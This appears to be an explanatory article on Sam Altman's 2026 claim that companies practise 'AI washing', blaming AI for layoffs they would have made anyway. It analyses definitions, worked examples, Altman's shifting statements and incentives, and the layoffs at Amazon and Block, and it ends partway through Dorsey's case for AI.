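# Sam Altman's claim that companies blame AI for layoffs they would have made anyway

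## What Altman said in New Delhi, and what "AI washing" means

In discussions of layoffs, "AI washing" means blaming artificial intelligence for job cuts that the employer would have made anyway. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, used the term on 19 February 2026 in an interview with CNBC-TV18, an Indian business news channel. He was in New Delhi for the India AI Impact Summit. Altman said some companies were blaming AI in this way, but he also thought AI's real effect on jobs was still to come.

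Employers had already been citing AI in layoff announcements for some time. Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a US firm that helps laid-off workers find new jobs and tracks announced cuts, counted about 55,000 US layoffs in 2025 for which employers gave AI as a reason. Gizmodo's *Sam Altman Says Companies Are ‘AI Washing’ Layoffs* reports this figure alongside Altman's remarks. Many economists doubted this explanation. HRD's *US firms accused of ‘AI‑washing’ job cuts*, which summarises a Guardian report, says they pointed instead to tariffs, the wish for higher profits, and overhiring during the pandemic.

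The dispute is hard to settle because nobody can observe what the employer would have done if AI had not been available. A company's announcement, a legal filing or a share price can make one answer more likely than another, and the main difficulty is judging by how much.

### The interview

Altman's remarks on layoffs were a few sentences long. Rogelberg's *Sam Altman says the quiet part out loud* (2026), an article in the business magazine Fortune, quotes him as first admitting that he did not know "what the exact percentage is". He said there was "some AI washing", which he explained as people "blaming AI for layoffs that they would otherwise do", and also "some real displacement by AI of different kinds of jobs". Displacement is the loss of a job, or of an opening, because AI now does the work. Capacity's *OpenAI CEO* (2026), an article in a trade magazine for the telecoms and data-centre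 business, reports that he expected "more of the latter over time", meaning displacement. Most other accounts left that phrase out.

He then said that people would find "new kinds of jobs", as they had in earlier technological revolutions, but he expected the real impact of AI doing jobs to "begin to be palpable" in the next few years. Elsewhere that day, according to Reuters' *Altman warns of job losses, hails India’s influence at AI summit* (2026), he said that AI "will definitely impact the job market" and that people would find better things to do.

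This is a modest claim, limited by the word "some." Altman named no company, gave no share, and did not explain why the companies he had in mind would have cut jobs anyway. The unknown percentage could be the share of companies that misuse AI as an explanation or the share of the jobs in their announcements, and the two can differ a good deal.

The forecast is even vaguer, because it says only that the effect will "begin" to be noticeable within "the next few years" and gives no size or specific date. It does imply that the effect was not yet palpable in February 2026, which people can check. The two halves of the claim are also independent. Companies could be falsely blaming AI for layoffs on a large scale while real displacement grows, so a finding that supports one half is not evidence for or against the other.

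Much of the coverage made him sound surer than he was. Where Altman had spoken of "some" washing, TechRadar's *Sam Altman says some companies are ‘AI washing’ by blaming unrelated layoffs* (2026) wrote in its text of "many companies", and ITPro's *Sam Altman just said what everyone is thinking about AI layoffs* had him believing that "a significant portion" of AI layoffs had other causes. The headline of Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI's Sam Altman warns that firms are using 'AI washing'* (2026) stretched the practice "across the globe". Capacity went furthest, with a headline declaring AI "not to blame for layoffs", although the article beneath it quotes him on real displacement. (He did use stronger words himself three weeks later, when Fortune (2026) reported him saying that "almost every company" making layoffs blamed AI, whether or not AI was the cause.)

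Other writers added a motive for blaming AI. People Matters' *Some companies are using AI as cover for cost-cutting measures* attributes that statement to Altman in its headline, but the remarks it quotes don't mention costs. *Why Sam Altman Says AI is Being Falsely Blamed for Job Losses* (Sharma, 2026) says he accused companies of hiding over-hiring and poor financial planning, though neither charge appears in the quoted remarks. It also changes the date of the interview to 23 February. The overhiring explanation came from other people. Oxford Economics, a forecasting firm, had offered it in January, and ITPro printed the firm's view alongside Altman's words. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen was far blunter in March, when he told the 20VC podcast that essentially every large company was overstaffed by at least 25%, many by 75%, and that they now had "the silver bullet excuse" of AI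 (Fortune, 2026).

The addition changes what would count as evidence. Someone testing Andreessen's version would check how fast each company hired from 2020 to 2022 and whether the later cuts reversed that growth. Altman's version allows any reason, including overhiring, lost sales, a merger or a new chief executive who prefers smaller teams, as long as the company would have made the cuts anyway.

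Fortune republished Rogelberg's article on 3 May 2026 with new material, including the April decision by Snap, the owner of Snapchat, to lay off about 1,000 people. Altman had spoken some two months earlier, but a reader who sees only this version could easily think he was commenting on Snap. OODA Loop's *Sam Altman says the quiet part out loud* reproduces the original wording, which confirms the earlier date.

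### From products to layoffs

Altman did not invent the term "AI washing", although Fortune credited tech leaders including him with coining it. It follows the pattern of "greenwashing", the practice of exaggerating a company's environmental record. According to TechSpot, a technology news site, the term was first used to criticize vendors who sold products as "AI-powered" without meaningful machine learning behind them. The US Securities and Exchange Commission, which polices what companies tell investors, warned against the practice and later charged two investment advisers over claims about their use of AI.

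People later began using the term for layoffs, a shift that Built In's *Did AI Really Take Your Job, or Is it 'AI Washing'?* also records. The two senses can overlap, because a company that says AI has replaced 1,000 of its staff is also claiming to have AI that can do the work of 1,000 people. If it has no such AI, it is both exaggerating its technology and giving a false reason for the layoffs.

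The newer sense of "AI washing" had been in print for weeks when Altman spoke to CNBC-TV18. The market research firm Forrester had used it in a report that the New York Times quoted in an article dated 1 February. Forrester defined it as "attributing financially motivated cuts to future AI implementation", according to PYMNTS's *AI Layoff News Sparks ‘AI Washing’ Worries*, which relayed the Times story. On 2 February, Small (2026) put the question in the title of *50,000 Workers Were Told AI Took Their Jobs. Was It Really ‘AI-Washing’?* to experts for the magazine Entrepreneur. On 10 February, nine days before the interview, Zillman (2026) applied the term in *‘AI-washing’ and ‘forever layoffs’* both to companies using AI as a pretext and to companies cutting too early because they hoped for gains from AI.

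These writers did not all mean the same thing by AI washing. Rogelberg defines it as "falsely attributing" cuts to AI. Built In's definition requires the company to blame AI "disingenuously", but the real story only has to be more complicated than the one the company tells. TechSpot looks at whether the AI tools are running at scale and doing the tasks of the people who leave. Forrester applies the term to companies that blame financially motivated cuts on AI technology that has yet to arrive.

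Altman's definition of AI washing, blaming AI for layoffs that companies "would otherwise do", is the narrowest and the easiest to state exactly. It depends only on whether the employer would have made the same cuts without AI, not on whether anybody lied. If a chief executive sincerely blames AI for 1,000 layoffs that falling sales would have forced by the summer anyway, that counts as AI washing under Altman's definition, even though the executive is only mistaken.

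### Five kinds of AI-attributed layoff

An AI-attributed layoff is any job cut for which the employer names AI as a reason, whether or not that is true. Altman divided such layoffs into AI washing and displacement. But a layoff described as "because of AI" can have at least five different explanations, three of which don't fit well into either category.

In the simplest case, AI already does the work of the people laid off. In September 2025, Marc Benioff, the chief executive of the business software company Salesforce, said he had laid off 4,000 workers because AI meant he needed "less heads", according to the business newsletter The Daily Upside. If that account is right, AI displaced those workers and Benioff was honest in saying so.

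Sometimes an employer makes an anticipatory layoff, cutting jobs now because it expects AI to do the work later. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, gave the reasoning for such cuts in a summer 2025 memo, telling staff he expected the corporate workforce to shrink as the company gained efficiency from AI. Molly Kinder, who studies AI and work at the Brookings Institution, regards such cuts as a strategic signal to markets, according to TechSpot.

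Companies can also cut jobs to pay for AI, which is an AI-funding layoff. Small reported that Pinterest, the image-sharing company, announced it would cut 15% of its workforce to move resources to AI-focused roles. The money saved on salaries goes to AI specialists or, at other companies, to chips, data centres and software. A company can do this without believing that AI can do the departing staff's work.

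AI affected jobs in a different way at Chegg, which sells study help to students. The company cut its workforce by 45% in October 2025 and blamed the "new realities of AI", which had reduced its traffic and revenue. Chegg's staff lost their jobs because other companies' AI drew customers away, much as a cheaper human rival might have.

The last kind is pure pretext, where AI had nothing to do with the decision. No company admits to this, so the descriptions come from outsiders. Martha Gimbel, who runs the Yale Budget Lab, a research centre on economic policy, told Rogelberg that companies were blaming AI for thin margins and weak revenue that came from handling cautious consumers and geopolitical tension badly. The Week's *Companies are increasingly AI washing* cites the New York Times as observing that blaming AI may cause less controversy than admitting to bad planning.

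Whether each case counts as AI washing depends on the definition. Altman's strict definition covers only layoffs that a company blames on AI but would have made anyway. A looser one, closer to how Forrester and TechSpot use the term, covers any announcement that credits AI with work it is not yet doing.

| What lies behind "because of AI" | Would the cut have happened without AI? | Strict definition | Loose definition |
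|---|---|---|---|
| AI already does the work | No | Not washing | Not washing |
| The employer expects AI to do the work later | No, if the expectation drove the decision | Not washing | Washing |
| The cut pays for AI | No, if the spending on AI forced it | Not washing | Washing, if the employer implies that AI does the work |
| AI took the firm's customers | No | Not washing | Not washing |
| AI is only a pretext | Yes | Washing | Washing |

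The two definitions classify anticipatory and AI-funding layoffs differently, and much of the public dispute is about those layoffs. People who use the loose definition have a fair point, because the worker hears that a machine has taken over her job when none has. But the strict definition also reflects a real fact, which is that she would still be employed without AI. An anticipatory layoff can be a mistake and still be an effect of AI. Forrester predicts that companies will quietly reverse over half of the layoffs they attribute to AI, once they discover how hard the departed staff are to replace. Each reversal would show that the employer's expectation was wrong, but the employer could still have made the layoff because of it.

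The same distinction limits what Forrester's best-known finding can prove. The firm's analyst J.P. Gownder and his team have spent months asking companies that announce AI-driven layoffs whether they already have a mature AI system, in use at scale, that could do the jobs they are cutting. Gownder says in IBTimes UK's *The 'Dirty Secret' Behind AI Layoffs* that nine in ten do not. He is not sceptical of the technology in general, since Forrester expects AI and automation to eliminate about 10.4 million US jobs by 2030. His question is a good test for displacement, the first row of the table, but it can't distinguish between the other rows. A company would have to answer no whether it cut jobs in anticipation of AI, cut them to buy chips, lost its customers to a chatbot or made the whole thing up. The finding is therefore much stronger evidence that little of the work had passed to AI when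 the cuts came than that nine in ten of the cuts would have happened anyway.

One variant is hard to classify under either definition. ITPro cites a Morgan Stanley report from January 2026 which suggested that businesses were using AI as a "license to reduce headcount". Suppose a board has wanted a smaller company for years, but only dares to cut jobs once it can cite AI as a respectable reason. Without AI the cut would not have happened, so on a literal reading of the strict definition it is not washing, which seems wrong. A sensible fix is to ask whether the board would have made the cut if AI had been useless to the business but still available as an excuse. It would have, so the cut counts as washing.

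### A worked example

Real announcements mix these cases, so a yes-or-no verdict on a whole company is usually too crude. Suppose a firm cuts 1,000 jobs "because of AI". Suppose also that its sales are falling and that it would have cut 700 of those jobs if AI had never been available. The effect of AI on the firm's layoffs is the difference between the two numbers:

1,000 − 700 = 300 jobs

The washed share of the announcement is the number of cuts that would have happened anyway, divided by the number announced:

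700 ÷ 1,000 = 70%

The firm's announcement is partly true. 300 people did lose their jobs because of AI, but the firm overstates the effect more than threefold.

Outsiders see only the 1,000 layoffs. They cannot see that 700 would have happened without AI, and the company could have made the same announcement whether AI had caused all of the cuts or none. The company itself may not know. To find out, its finance department would need a staffing plan that assumed AI did not exist, and a company busy adopting AI has little reason to write one. There is also no list of which 300 people lost their jobs because of AI, and all 1,000 received the same explanation.

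Timing also affects the figure. If the firm would have made the other 300 cuts a year later without AI, then AI brought them forward, and whether they count as an effect of AI depends on the period measured. An announcement can also understate the effect of AI. If a growing firm would have hired 200 people but instead cuts 1,000 because of AI, it has 1,200 fewer jobs than it would have had, but it announces only the 1,000 cuts.

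The 300 may also include workers whom AI has not displaced. Perhaps AI now does the work of 100 of them, and the firm let the other 200 go because it expected AI to do their work soon. Altman's two categories, washing and displacement, would then cover 800 of the 1,000 jobs, and the other 200 would fit neither.

The percentage Altman didn't give needs a definition before anyone can look for it, because it could be a share of companies or of jobs. If a second firm cuts 100 jobs and correctly blames AI for all of them, half of the two companies have engaged in AI washing, but 64% of the layoffs (700 out of 1,100) were wrongly blamed on AI. Counting every layoff that employers attribute to AI gives 1,100, when AI caused only 400. A sceptic who excludes every announcement with another plausible cause counts only the second firm's 100, which is 300 too few.

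The nearest substitute for the missing number is a similar company that made similar cuts without mentioning AI. An observer quoted in Quartz offers ASML, the Dutch maker of chip-manufacturing machines, as an example. ASML cut 1,700 jobs in January 2026 while reporting strong results, and its chief financial officer said the company wanted fewer layers and wanted its engineers to be able to get on with their work. Prosperous technology companies evidently do cut staff for such reasons, which makes it easier to believe that some of the companies naming AI would have done so too. The example doesn't show how many would have, and a company that doesn't mention AI may still have had AI in its plans.

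## Altman's other statements on AI and jobs, and his interest in the matter

Altman gave no figures in New Delhi, so his claim depends partly on his credibility. He runs a company that sells AI to the kind of employer whose explanations for layoffs he doubted. He has talked publicly about AI and jobs since at least 2023. Since then, his long-range forecast has changed less than his account of AI's current effects on jobs.

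### The forecasts of 2023 and 2025

In 2023 Altman complained to The Atlantic, a US magazine, that many people in AI were pretending it would only ever assist workers. His own view became the title of a Futurism article, *Jobs are definitely going to go away, full stop*. That June, Fortune (2023) reported that he expected AI to progress to ten-minute tasks and then hour-long ones, with people still working out how the pieces fitted together. For the moment, though, he thought AI was more likely to make workers "dramatically more efficient" than to replace them.

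In his blog essay *The Gentle Singularity* (June 2025), Altman expected "whole classes of jobs going away", but also enough new wealth to make new social policies possible. On 22 July he told an audience of bankers and regulators that some classes of jobs would disappear and new ones would appear, according to the Federal Reserve's *Transcript of Integrated Review of the Capital Framework for Large Banks Conference* (2025). He said customer support was "totally, totally gone", and that an AI support agent could already do everything a human one could and "does not make mistakes". Yet he had begun his remarks on the labour market by warning that "no one knows what happens next". *Sam Altman says Gen Z are the ‘luckiest’ kids in history* (Lichtenberg, 2025) reports that in August he again expected some classes of jobs to "totally go away" and said he would still feel lucky to be graduating.

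The Federal Reserve talk also contains his clearest explanation of how AI could take over most of the tasks in a job without reducing the number of jobs. Programmers had become ten times more productive, he said, and the world might want a hundred or even a thousand times more software. The number of programmers needed, relative to before, is the growth in demand divided by the growth in output per person. With the lower of his two figures for demand:

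100 ÷ 10 = 10

There would be work for ten times as many programmers. If demand only tripled, there would be work for 3 ÷ 10 = 0.3 times as many, and seven in ten would have to find other work. The result depends on the figure for demand, and Altman gave no source for his.

### The speech in New Delhi

Altman addressed the AI summit on 19 February 2026, the same day as the CNBC-TV18 interview. Digital Watch's *Keynote-Sam Altman* (2026) has a transcript, and a recording on Dailymotion shows that he spent about one of his eight minutes on jobs. He said that "current jobs are going to get disrupted" as AI did more of the work that drives the economy, and that it would be "very hard to outwork a GPU in many ways" (a GPU is the kind of chip that runs AI). But he also said that people care far more about other people than about machines, and that "we always find new and better things to do". He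 did not mention layoffs or companies that give false reasons for them.

The rest of the speech was much bolder than the interview. Altman thought early versions of superintelligence might be only a couple of years away, and that at some point such a system would run a major company better than any executive. He said that by the end of 2028, more of the world's intellectual capacity could be inside data centres than outside them, though he acknowledged this could be wrong. These forecasts are hard to reconcile with an effect on jobs that only begins to be noticeable in the next few years, unless employers are very slow to adopt AI, as he seems to expect. NE Herald's *OpenAI chief Sam Altman says AI will reshape jobs* (2026) quotes him, on the same visit, as saying that change would come more slowly than some in the industry predicted "because societies always have more inertia", but would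 eventually be "huge".

### From "painful adjustment" to "delighted to be wrong"

Three weeks later, at an infrastructure conference held by the investment firm BlackRock, Altman sounded gloomier. He said that capitalism had depended on a balance of power between labour and capital, and that this balance changes if people in many current jobs can't outwork a GPU. He expected "a painful adjustment" over the next few years, but said he was not "a long-term jobs doomer" (Rev transcript, *Altman speaks at BlackRock's US Infrastructure Summit*).

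On 26 May Altman spoke by video to a Commonwealth Bank of Australia conference in Sydney. Claims Journal's *OpenAI’s Altman Says AI Unlikely to Lead to ‘Jobs Apocalypse’* (2026), a reprint of a Reuters report, quotes him as saying that OpenAI had been "roughly right" about the technology and "pretty wrong" about its social and economic effects. He had expected AI to have eliminated more entry-level white-collar jobs by then, and was "delighted to be wrong about this". He cited no employment figures, but described how he had let an AI answer his messages, found that he cared about dealing with people himself, and gone back to answering some of them. The experience had persuaded him that the future of jobs would probably look very different from what he had expected, and he did not foresee the "jobs apocalypse" that some AI companies talk about.

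OpenAI had already published a more careful version of this view in *Modeling an AI jobs transition* (25 April 2026), which covers 921 occupations and 148 million US jobs. It argues that an occupation can survive even if AI can do many of its tasks, because customers may want a human, institutions may need somebody to hold accountable, or lower prices may raise demand. It also reports that early evidence shows no simple pattern of displacement.

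Rogelberg (2026), in *Sam Altman and Dario Amodei are both walking back their AI jobs*, treats Altman's remarks in Sydney as a reversal of his June 2025 warnings about entry-level roles. The only remark she quotes from that month is that "a lot of jobs will go away", which gives no date and doesn't mention entry-level work. Altman also retracted less than the headlines suggested. He admitted a mistake about timing and doubted that an apocalypse was coming, but he added that the risk he had feared "still may" come about.

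On 1 June, at a data centre under construction in Michigan, he told CNBC (2026) that he had underestimated how "jagged" AI models would be. He meant that they are brilliant at some things and poor at others, such as supervising long and complex work. He expected this unevenness to last "much longer". The interviewer reminded him that OpenAI had introduced its GPT-5.2 model by saying it outperformed professionals in 44 occupations. Altman replied that he wished the company had said "at small tasks in 44 occupations".

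He also went well beyond his February remarks on AI washing. He said that, as a general rule, the companies attributing layoffs to AI were "the ones adopting AI the least", and that AI was "a convenient way to explain" the layoffs. He added that, among the companies he knew, those that had adopted AI the most were also hiring the most.

In August, Altman said on David Senra's podcast that the AI industry had spent years talking about extinction and lost jobs without explaining AI's benefits. He thought AI could bring the greatest boom in small businesses ever, according to Free Press Journal's *Sam Altman Says AI Industry Has Failed To Explain Its Benefits* (2026). But in October, speaking to business students at Stanford, he again predicted large job losses. Fore (2026), in *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman shares his ‘chronic disappointment’ in Gen Z*, reports him saying that AI will entirely handle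 "wide swaths" of current jobs, at least as people do them today, though more slowly than many people expect.

### Which statements conflict

Most of these statements are consistent if Altman's forecasts are separated from his claims about the present. He has said since 2025 that AI will end some kinds of work, that people will find other kinds, and that they will still want to deal with each other. His remarks at Stanford were similar. In Sydney he admitted that AI had eliminated few jobs by May 2026, which is compatible with believing that it will eliminate many later. His forecast there that no "jobs apocalypse" was coming is harder to reconcile with what he said at Stanford. The two agree only if most people whose work AI takes over find something else to do, as he has said all along they will. The Sydney admission also supports the first half of his claim in New Delhi, because if AI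 has displaced few people, many of the employers who say it has displaced their staff are probably wrong.

The Stanford remark is also weaker than it sounds. In the words Fore quotes directly, AI will do "huge numbers of tasks" better, cheaper and faster; "jobs" comes from the paraphrase around "wide swaths". The phrase about jobs as people do them today could also cover jobs that change rather than disappear. An accountant who stops preparing accounts and spends the day advising clients would have lost her old job in Altman's sense while remaining employed.

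Two conflicts are harder to explain away. The first is over customer support. In July 2025 Altman described an AI that already did the whole job without mistakes, but by June 2026 he said that models did small tasks superbly and long, complex ones badly. Perhaps customer support is simple enough to be an exception, but he did not say so. The second is over the future. In February he thought AI might be a couple of years from early superintelligence, but in June he thought people would keep supervising it for "much longer". Both can be true only if early superintelligence is still bad at supervision, or if "much longer" means two or three years.

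### What he stands to gain

OpenAI has reasons to want the public to worry less about AI. Reuters reported in October 2025 that the company could seek a valuation of $1 trillion in a public share offering and raise at least $60 billion. By the time Altman spoke at the Sydney conference, it expected to file for the offering within weeks. In Wallstreetcn's *奥特曼认错、阿莫迪改口* (2026), a Chinese article on the industry's change of tone, the AI strategy consultant Bob Hutchins connects that change to selling shares. He argues that in 2025 chief executives were talking to the technology press, which liked bold statements, but in 2026 they were talking to bankers and small investors, and no company can win those people's trust while predicting mass unemployment. David Autor, a labour economist at MIT, says in the same article that playing down job losses helps AI companies build data centres and fend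 off regulation.

Altman himself supplied better evidence of the motive than either of them. At BlackRock, he said that almost every company making layoffs was blaming AI, in the middle of a list of "headwinds" that might slow AI adoption in the United States. The list also included AI's unpopularity, anger at data centres over electricity prices, and the debate about how much power companies should have relative to governments. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Sam Altman admits AI is killing the labor-capital balance*, likewise presents his 11 March appearance as an answer to public scepticism about AI. So Altman was discussing false blame as a problem for his industry, and he would have had reason to complain about it even if much of the blame were deserved.

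The share sale may explain why Altman stressed the good news in May, but it explains less than Hutchins suggests, because Altman was promising new kinds of work long before that. *Sam Altman's 'gentle singularity' message to an anxious public*, a fasterplease newsletter post on his June 2025 essay, already contrasted his optimism with the warnings of his rival Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic.

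He also gains when AI looks able to replace people. At BlackRock he described OpenAI's business as "selling tokens", the small units of text by which AI companies charge, and praised Indian founders who wanted to build a "zero person startup". The Michigan site where CNBC interviewed him will cost about $45 billion to $50 billion. Somebody has to pay for it, and an employer will pay far more for a system that can do a clerk's whole job than for one that helps the clerk write emails. A chief executive who announces that AI has replaced 1,000 people is giving OpenAI free advertising. On this argument, Altman was speaking against his own interest when he said that such announcements were often untrue, which makes his claim more believable.

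The two interests are compatible because they concern different periods. OpenAI benefits most if the public believes that AI isn't to blame for today's layoffs and customers believe that it will soon do a great deal of work. Altman told CNBC-TV18 almost exactly these two things. His June version is even better for sales, since an employer who hears that the heaviest users of AI are hiring the most can buy more of it without feeling guilty about jobs.

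### What his word is worth without data

A statement is good evidence to the extent that the speaker would have kept quiet had it been false. Take the June claim that companies blaming AI for layoffs are generally the ones using it least, and suppose a reader thinks it as likely to be true as false. Suppose also, with invented numbers, that Altman would say it with 90% probability if it were true and, because it suits him, with 60% probability if it were false. The reader's odds then move from 1 to 1 to:

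0.9 ÷ 0.6 = 1.5 to 1

That raises the probability from 50% to 60%. Altman's word is therefore weak evidence, and a reader who was unsure before should be nearly as unsure afterwards. It is even weaker evidence for the February claim, because hardly anybody doubted that "some" companies were blaming AI for cuts they would have made anyway.

Altman could provide much better evidence. OpenAI sells to employers and can presumably see how much each customer uses its products. Comparing that usage with the customers' layoffs and the reasons they gave would test the June claim directly. Altman spoke only of "the companies that I know", which may mean little more than the customers he happens to meet. Fast-growing companies also tend to have money for both AI and new staff, so even if the pattern is real, it doesn't show that AI led to the hiring.

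The Sydney admission is more credible because it embarrassed him. It is good evidence that AI had displaced fewer workers than he privately expected, but outsiders don't know what he expected, so little can be inferred from it about the actual number. It also weakens the second half of the New Delhi claim, that AI's impact on jobs will soon be palpable, because that is a forecast about the economy, the kind he says he gets "pretty wrong".

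### Amodei, Suleyman and Andreessen

Amodei's company, Anthropic, makes Claude, the main competitor to ChatGPT. In 2025 he warned that half of entry-level white-collar jobs could disappear within five years and that unemployment could reach 20%, according to Wallstreetcn. Rogelberg omits "entry-level", which makes the prediction much larger. In May 2026 Amodei said that if AI automates 90% of a job, people do the other 10%, which expands to fill their time and makes them about ten times as productive. As with the programmers, employment holds up only if customers want ten times as much of what those people produce. In an essay the following month, he explained that he had meant his warnings to help policymakers prepare, and said that lasting unemployment remained a risk. He had changed his emphasis more than his forecast. Anthropic was also about to sell shares to the public, so the suspicion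 about Altman's timing applies to Amodei too.

Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, has made the prediction that is easiest to check. In February 2026 ITPro quoted him as telling the Financial Times that AI would fully automate most of the tasks of lawyers, accountants, project managers and marketing staff within 12 to 18 months. That period ends between February and August 2027. Because he was talking about tasks, he could be right even if most of those people still have jobs. Like Altman, he sells AI, but his forecast is aimed more at customers than Altman's remarks in Sydney, which were aimed more at the public.

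Altman allowed that AI is displacing some workers now, but Marc Andreessen, the investor who called AI a "silver bullet excuse" for shedding surplus staff, called the whole idea "100% incorrect", according to Angelo (2026), *Marc Andreessen says AI layoffs are a farce*. One of his two arguments is that people who fear mass layoffs wrongly assume the economy contains a fixed amount of work. That argument is about total employment, so it doesn't explain why a particular company laid off particular workers, who can lose their jobs to AI even if the economy creates others.

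His second argument is that AI was not good enough until December 2025 to do any of the jobs that companies were cutting, so "it just can't have been AI". If he is right about the technology, AI did not displace the workers who were cut before then, though employers may still have cut jobs because they expected AI to improve, or to pay for it. The argument does not cover later cuts. Altman, who also doubts the layoff announcements, gave a similar date for the improvement, telling CNBC that coding models "got really good late last year, early this year". Employers who cut jobs after that could buy much better AI than those who cut them in the autumn of 2025.

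## Two disputed cases: the layoffs at Amazon and Block

Altman and Andreessen both say that AI's abilities leapt around the end of 2025. Amazon announced the first of two large rounds of layoffs before then, in October 2025. Block, the payments company that owns Square and Cash App, announced that it was cutting nearly half its staff in February 2026, a week after Altman's interview in New Delhi. News reports linked both companies' layoffs to AI, but Amazon's chief executive denied that AI had driven the cuts there. Block's chief executive gave AI as the main reason, then admitted hiring too many people.

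### What Amazon's executives said, in order

The link between AI and Amazon's layoffs dates from an email that Andy Jassy sent to staff on 17 June 2025, which Fortune (2025) reported the same day. Jassy wrote that Amazon would need fewer people in some of its current jobs and more in others. He said it was "hard to know exactly where this nets out", but he expected a smaller corporate workforce "in the next few years".

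Most of the email was about the future. Amazon had built or begun more than 1,000 generative AI services and applications, which Jassy called a small fraction of what it would eventually have. He wrote that many of the AI agents he was counting on (programs that carry out tasks on a user's behalf) did not exist yet. He listed some AI that Amazon already used internally, including demand forecasting and a rebuilt customer service chatbot, but he did not claim that any of it had replaced anyone, and he announced no layoffs. He repeated the forecast on CNBC two weeks later (Fortune, 2025).

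The first cut came on 28 October (Haworth, 2025, *Amazon set to cut 14,000 jobs from corporate workforce*). In a message that Amazon published, Beth Galetti, the senior vice president in charge of personnel, told staff that the corporate workforce would shrink by about 14,000 roles. She presented the cut as a continuation of Jassy's effort, begun the year before, to remove layers of management and reduce bureaucracy. She also wanted to move resources to the company's "biggest bets". She mentioned AI only near the end, when explaining why a company that was doing well would cut jobs. She wrote that AI was letting companies innovate much faster, so Amazon needed to be "organized more leanly".

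Two days later, on the quarterly earnings call, Jassy said the cut was "not really financially driven" and "not even really AI-driven, not right now at least". He gave the reason as "culture". Fortune (2025) took this to mean that the motive was "not at all financial", which is firmer than "not really". According to CRN's *Amazon Q3 Results*, he also said that Amazon had ended up with a lot more employees as it grew and entered more places and lines of business. His description of a company with too many layers comes close to admitting overhiring, although he didn't mention the pandemic.

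On 28 January 2026 Amazon announced a further cut of about 16,000 roles (Bloomberg, *Amazon to Cut 16,000 Corporate Positions to Trim Bureaucracy*, 2026). In her message to staff (Amazon, 2026), Galetti repeated the October language about layers and bureaucracy and did not mention AI. She wrote that some teams had finished reorganising in October and others had not finished until January. This is plausible, because she had warned in October that Amazon would look for more layers to remove in 2026.

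Reporters then reintroduced the AI explanation. The Philadelphia Inquirer wrote above its story on the January cut, *Amazon cuts about 16,000 corporate jobs in the latest round of layoffs* (2026), that Amazon planned to replace corporate workers with generative AI and had been shrinking a workforce that swelled during the pandemic. DW, the German broadcaster, printed Jassy's forecast from the previous summer under its photograph. This background is relevant, but readers who see a June forecast beside a January layoff will naturally take the forecast as the reason for the layoff, and Amazon had not given it as the reason.

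### How much AI explains at Amazon

The two rounds are large in absolute terms but modest for a company of Amazon's size. California Insider puts the corporate workforce at roughly 350,000, so the October cut was about 4% of it, and both together come to:

30,000 ÷ 350,000 = 8.6%

Even the total of 30,000 is approximate. Galetti's October figure was a net reduction, after new hiring in some areas, while her January figure was the number of roles affected, and some people in those roles will have found other jobs inside Amazon. The overhiring explanation is also hard to test against Amazon's total headcount. Most of the company's more than 1.5 million employees work in warehouses, and a surge in warehouse hiring during the pandemic doesn't show that the offices were overstaffed.

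There is little evidence that AI was already doing the work of the people Amazon laid off. Jassy denied it, and four months earlier he had described Amazon as near the beginning of its use of AI. Fortune reported that the October cut mostly affected middle managers. That fits a plan to remove layers of management better than it fits automation, because Jassy expected AI to take over "rote work" first.

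An anticipatory layoff is harder to rule out. Jassy forecast a smaller corporate workforce in June, and the company began to shrink it in October. He did not withdraw that forecast when he said "not right now at least", and a company that expects to need fewer office staff in a few years has less reason to keep a manager it can already do without. Galetti argued instead that AI had sped up competition, so being slow now hurt Amazon more. That would make AI a cause of the layoffs even if it never did a manager's job. But Amazon began its campaign to cut management layers in 2024, before either argument appeared, and would probably have removed many of those layers anyway. AI may have made the cuts deeper or brought them forward.

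Amazon may also have cut jobs to free up money for AI. The Washington Examiner's *Amazon employees face layoffs as company frees up cash for AI spending* gives that as the purpose of the January cut. Some evidence supports this. Jassy wrote in June that Amazon was investing "quite expansively" in AI, and Galetti wrote of moving resources to the biggest bets. But Jassy also said the October cut was not really about finances, which could be true if Amazon could have afforded to keep the managers and buy the chips. Showing that AI spending forced the layoffs would require knowing what Amazon would have cut with a smaller AI budget.

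Galetti reported strong results, so losing customers to other companies' AI doesn't explain the layoffs. The remaining explanation is that AI was a pretext, but Amazon hardly blamed AI. It did not name AI as a reason for the January cut, and the October cut can be called AI-attributed only on the basis of Galetti's paragraph about being leaner. If that paragraph counts as blaming AI, Jassy came close to admitting AI washing two days later. Otherwise, the only AI washing came from people who read the June email into announcements that gave other reasons.

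### Block's workforce before the announcement

Block's case is harder because its chief executive, Jack Dorsey, did attribute the layoffs to AI. But he had already been trying to shrink the company for more than two years.

Block's workforce more than tripled between December 2019 and December 2022, according to figures posted by an X user and cited by The Decoder, an AI news site. Some of that growth came from acquisitions, as Block bought a majority stake in the music service Tidal in 2021 and acquired the lender Afterpay in 2022. In November 2023 it capped its headcount at 12,000 until the business grew significantly faster than the company. Dorsey wrote that the company's growth had "far outpaced the growth of our business and revenue", according to *Block Layoffs Continue as Jack Dorsey Cuts Jobs Again*, an article on the celebrity-news site Baller Alert that draws on reporting by Business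 Insider.

Block cut about 1,000 jobs in January 2024. Fortune (2024) reported that in July Dorsey abolished the separate business units and grouped everyone by function, such as engineering, design or sales. In November, Fortune (2024) cited a person who said Dorsey wanted to bring Block's operations closer to its early days as a smaller startup. Block cut another 931 jobs in March 2025. On 7 February 2026, 19 days before Dorsey's announcement about AI, Fortune (2026) reported that Block had been warning hundreds of employees during annual reviews that they might lose their jobs, and that up to 10% of the workforce was at risk as part of a broader overhaul.

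| Date | Block's employees | Source |
|---|---|---|
| December 2019 | 3,900 | The Decoder |
| December 2022 | 12,500 | The Decoder |
| Late 2023 | 13,000 | Baller Alert |
| Late November 2025 | Fewer than 11,000 | Fortune |
| February 2026, before the cut | Over 10,000 | Dorsey's letter to shareholders |
| Planned size after the cut | Just under 6,000 | Dorsey's letter to shareholders |

Block's later cuts largely reverse its pandemic hiring, as Andreessen's version of AI washing would predict. The company added 8,600 people between 2019 and 2022. Its planned size of just under 6,000 is about 6,500 below the 2022 figure, which reverses roughly three quarters of that growth. Block will still be about 50% larger than it was in 2019.

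### Dorsey's case for AI

On 26 February, Dorsey announced in a letter to shareholders and a note to staff that Block would cut more than 4,000 jobs. In Block's *Q4 2025 Shareholder Letter*, he wrote that "intelligence tools", his name for AI, had changed what it means to build and run a company. He said a much smaller team could do more and better work with the tools Block was building. He expected most companies to reach the same conclusion within a year and make similar changes.

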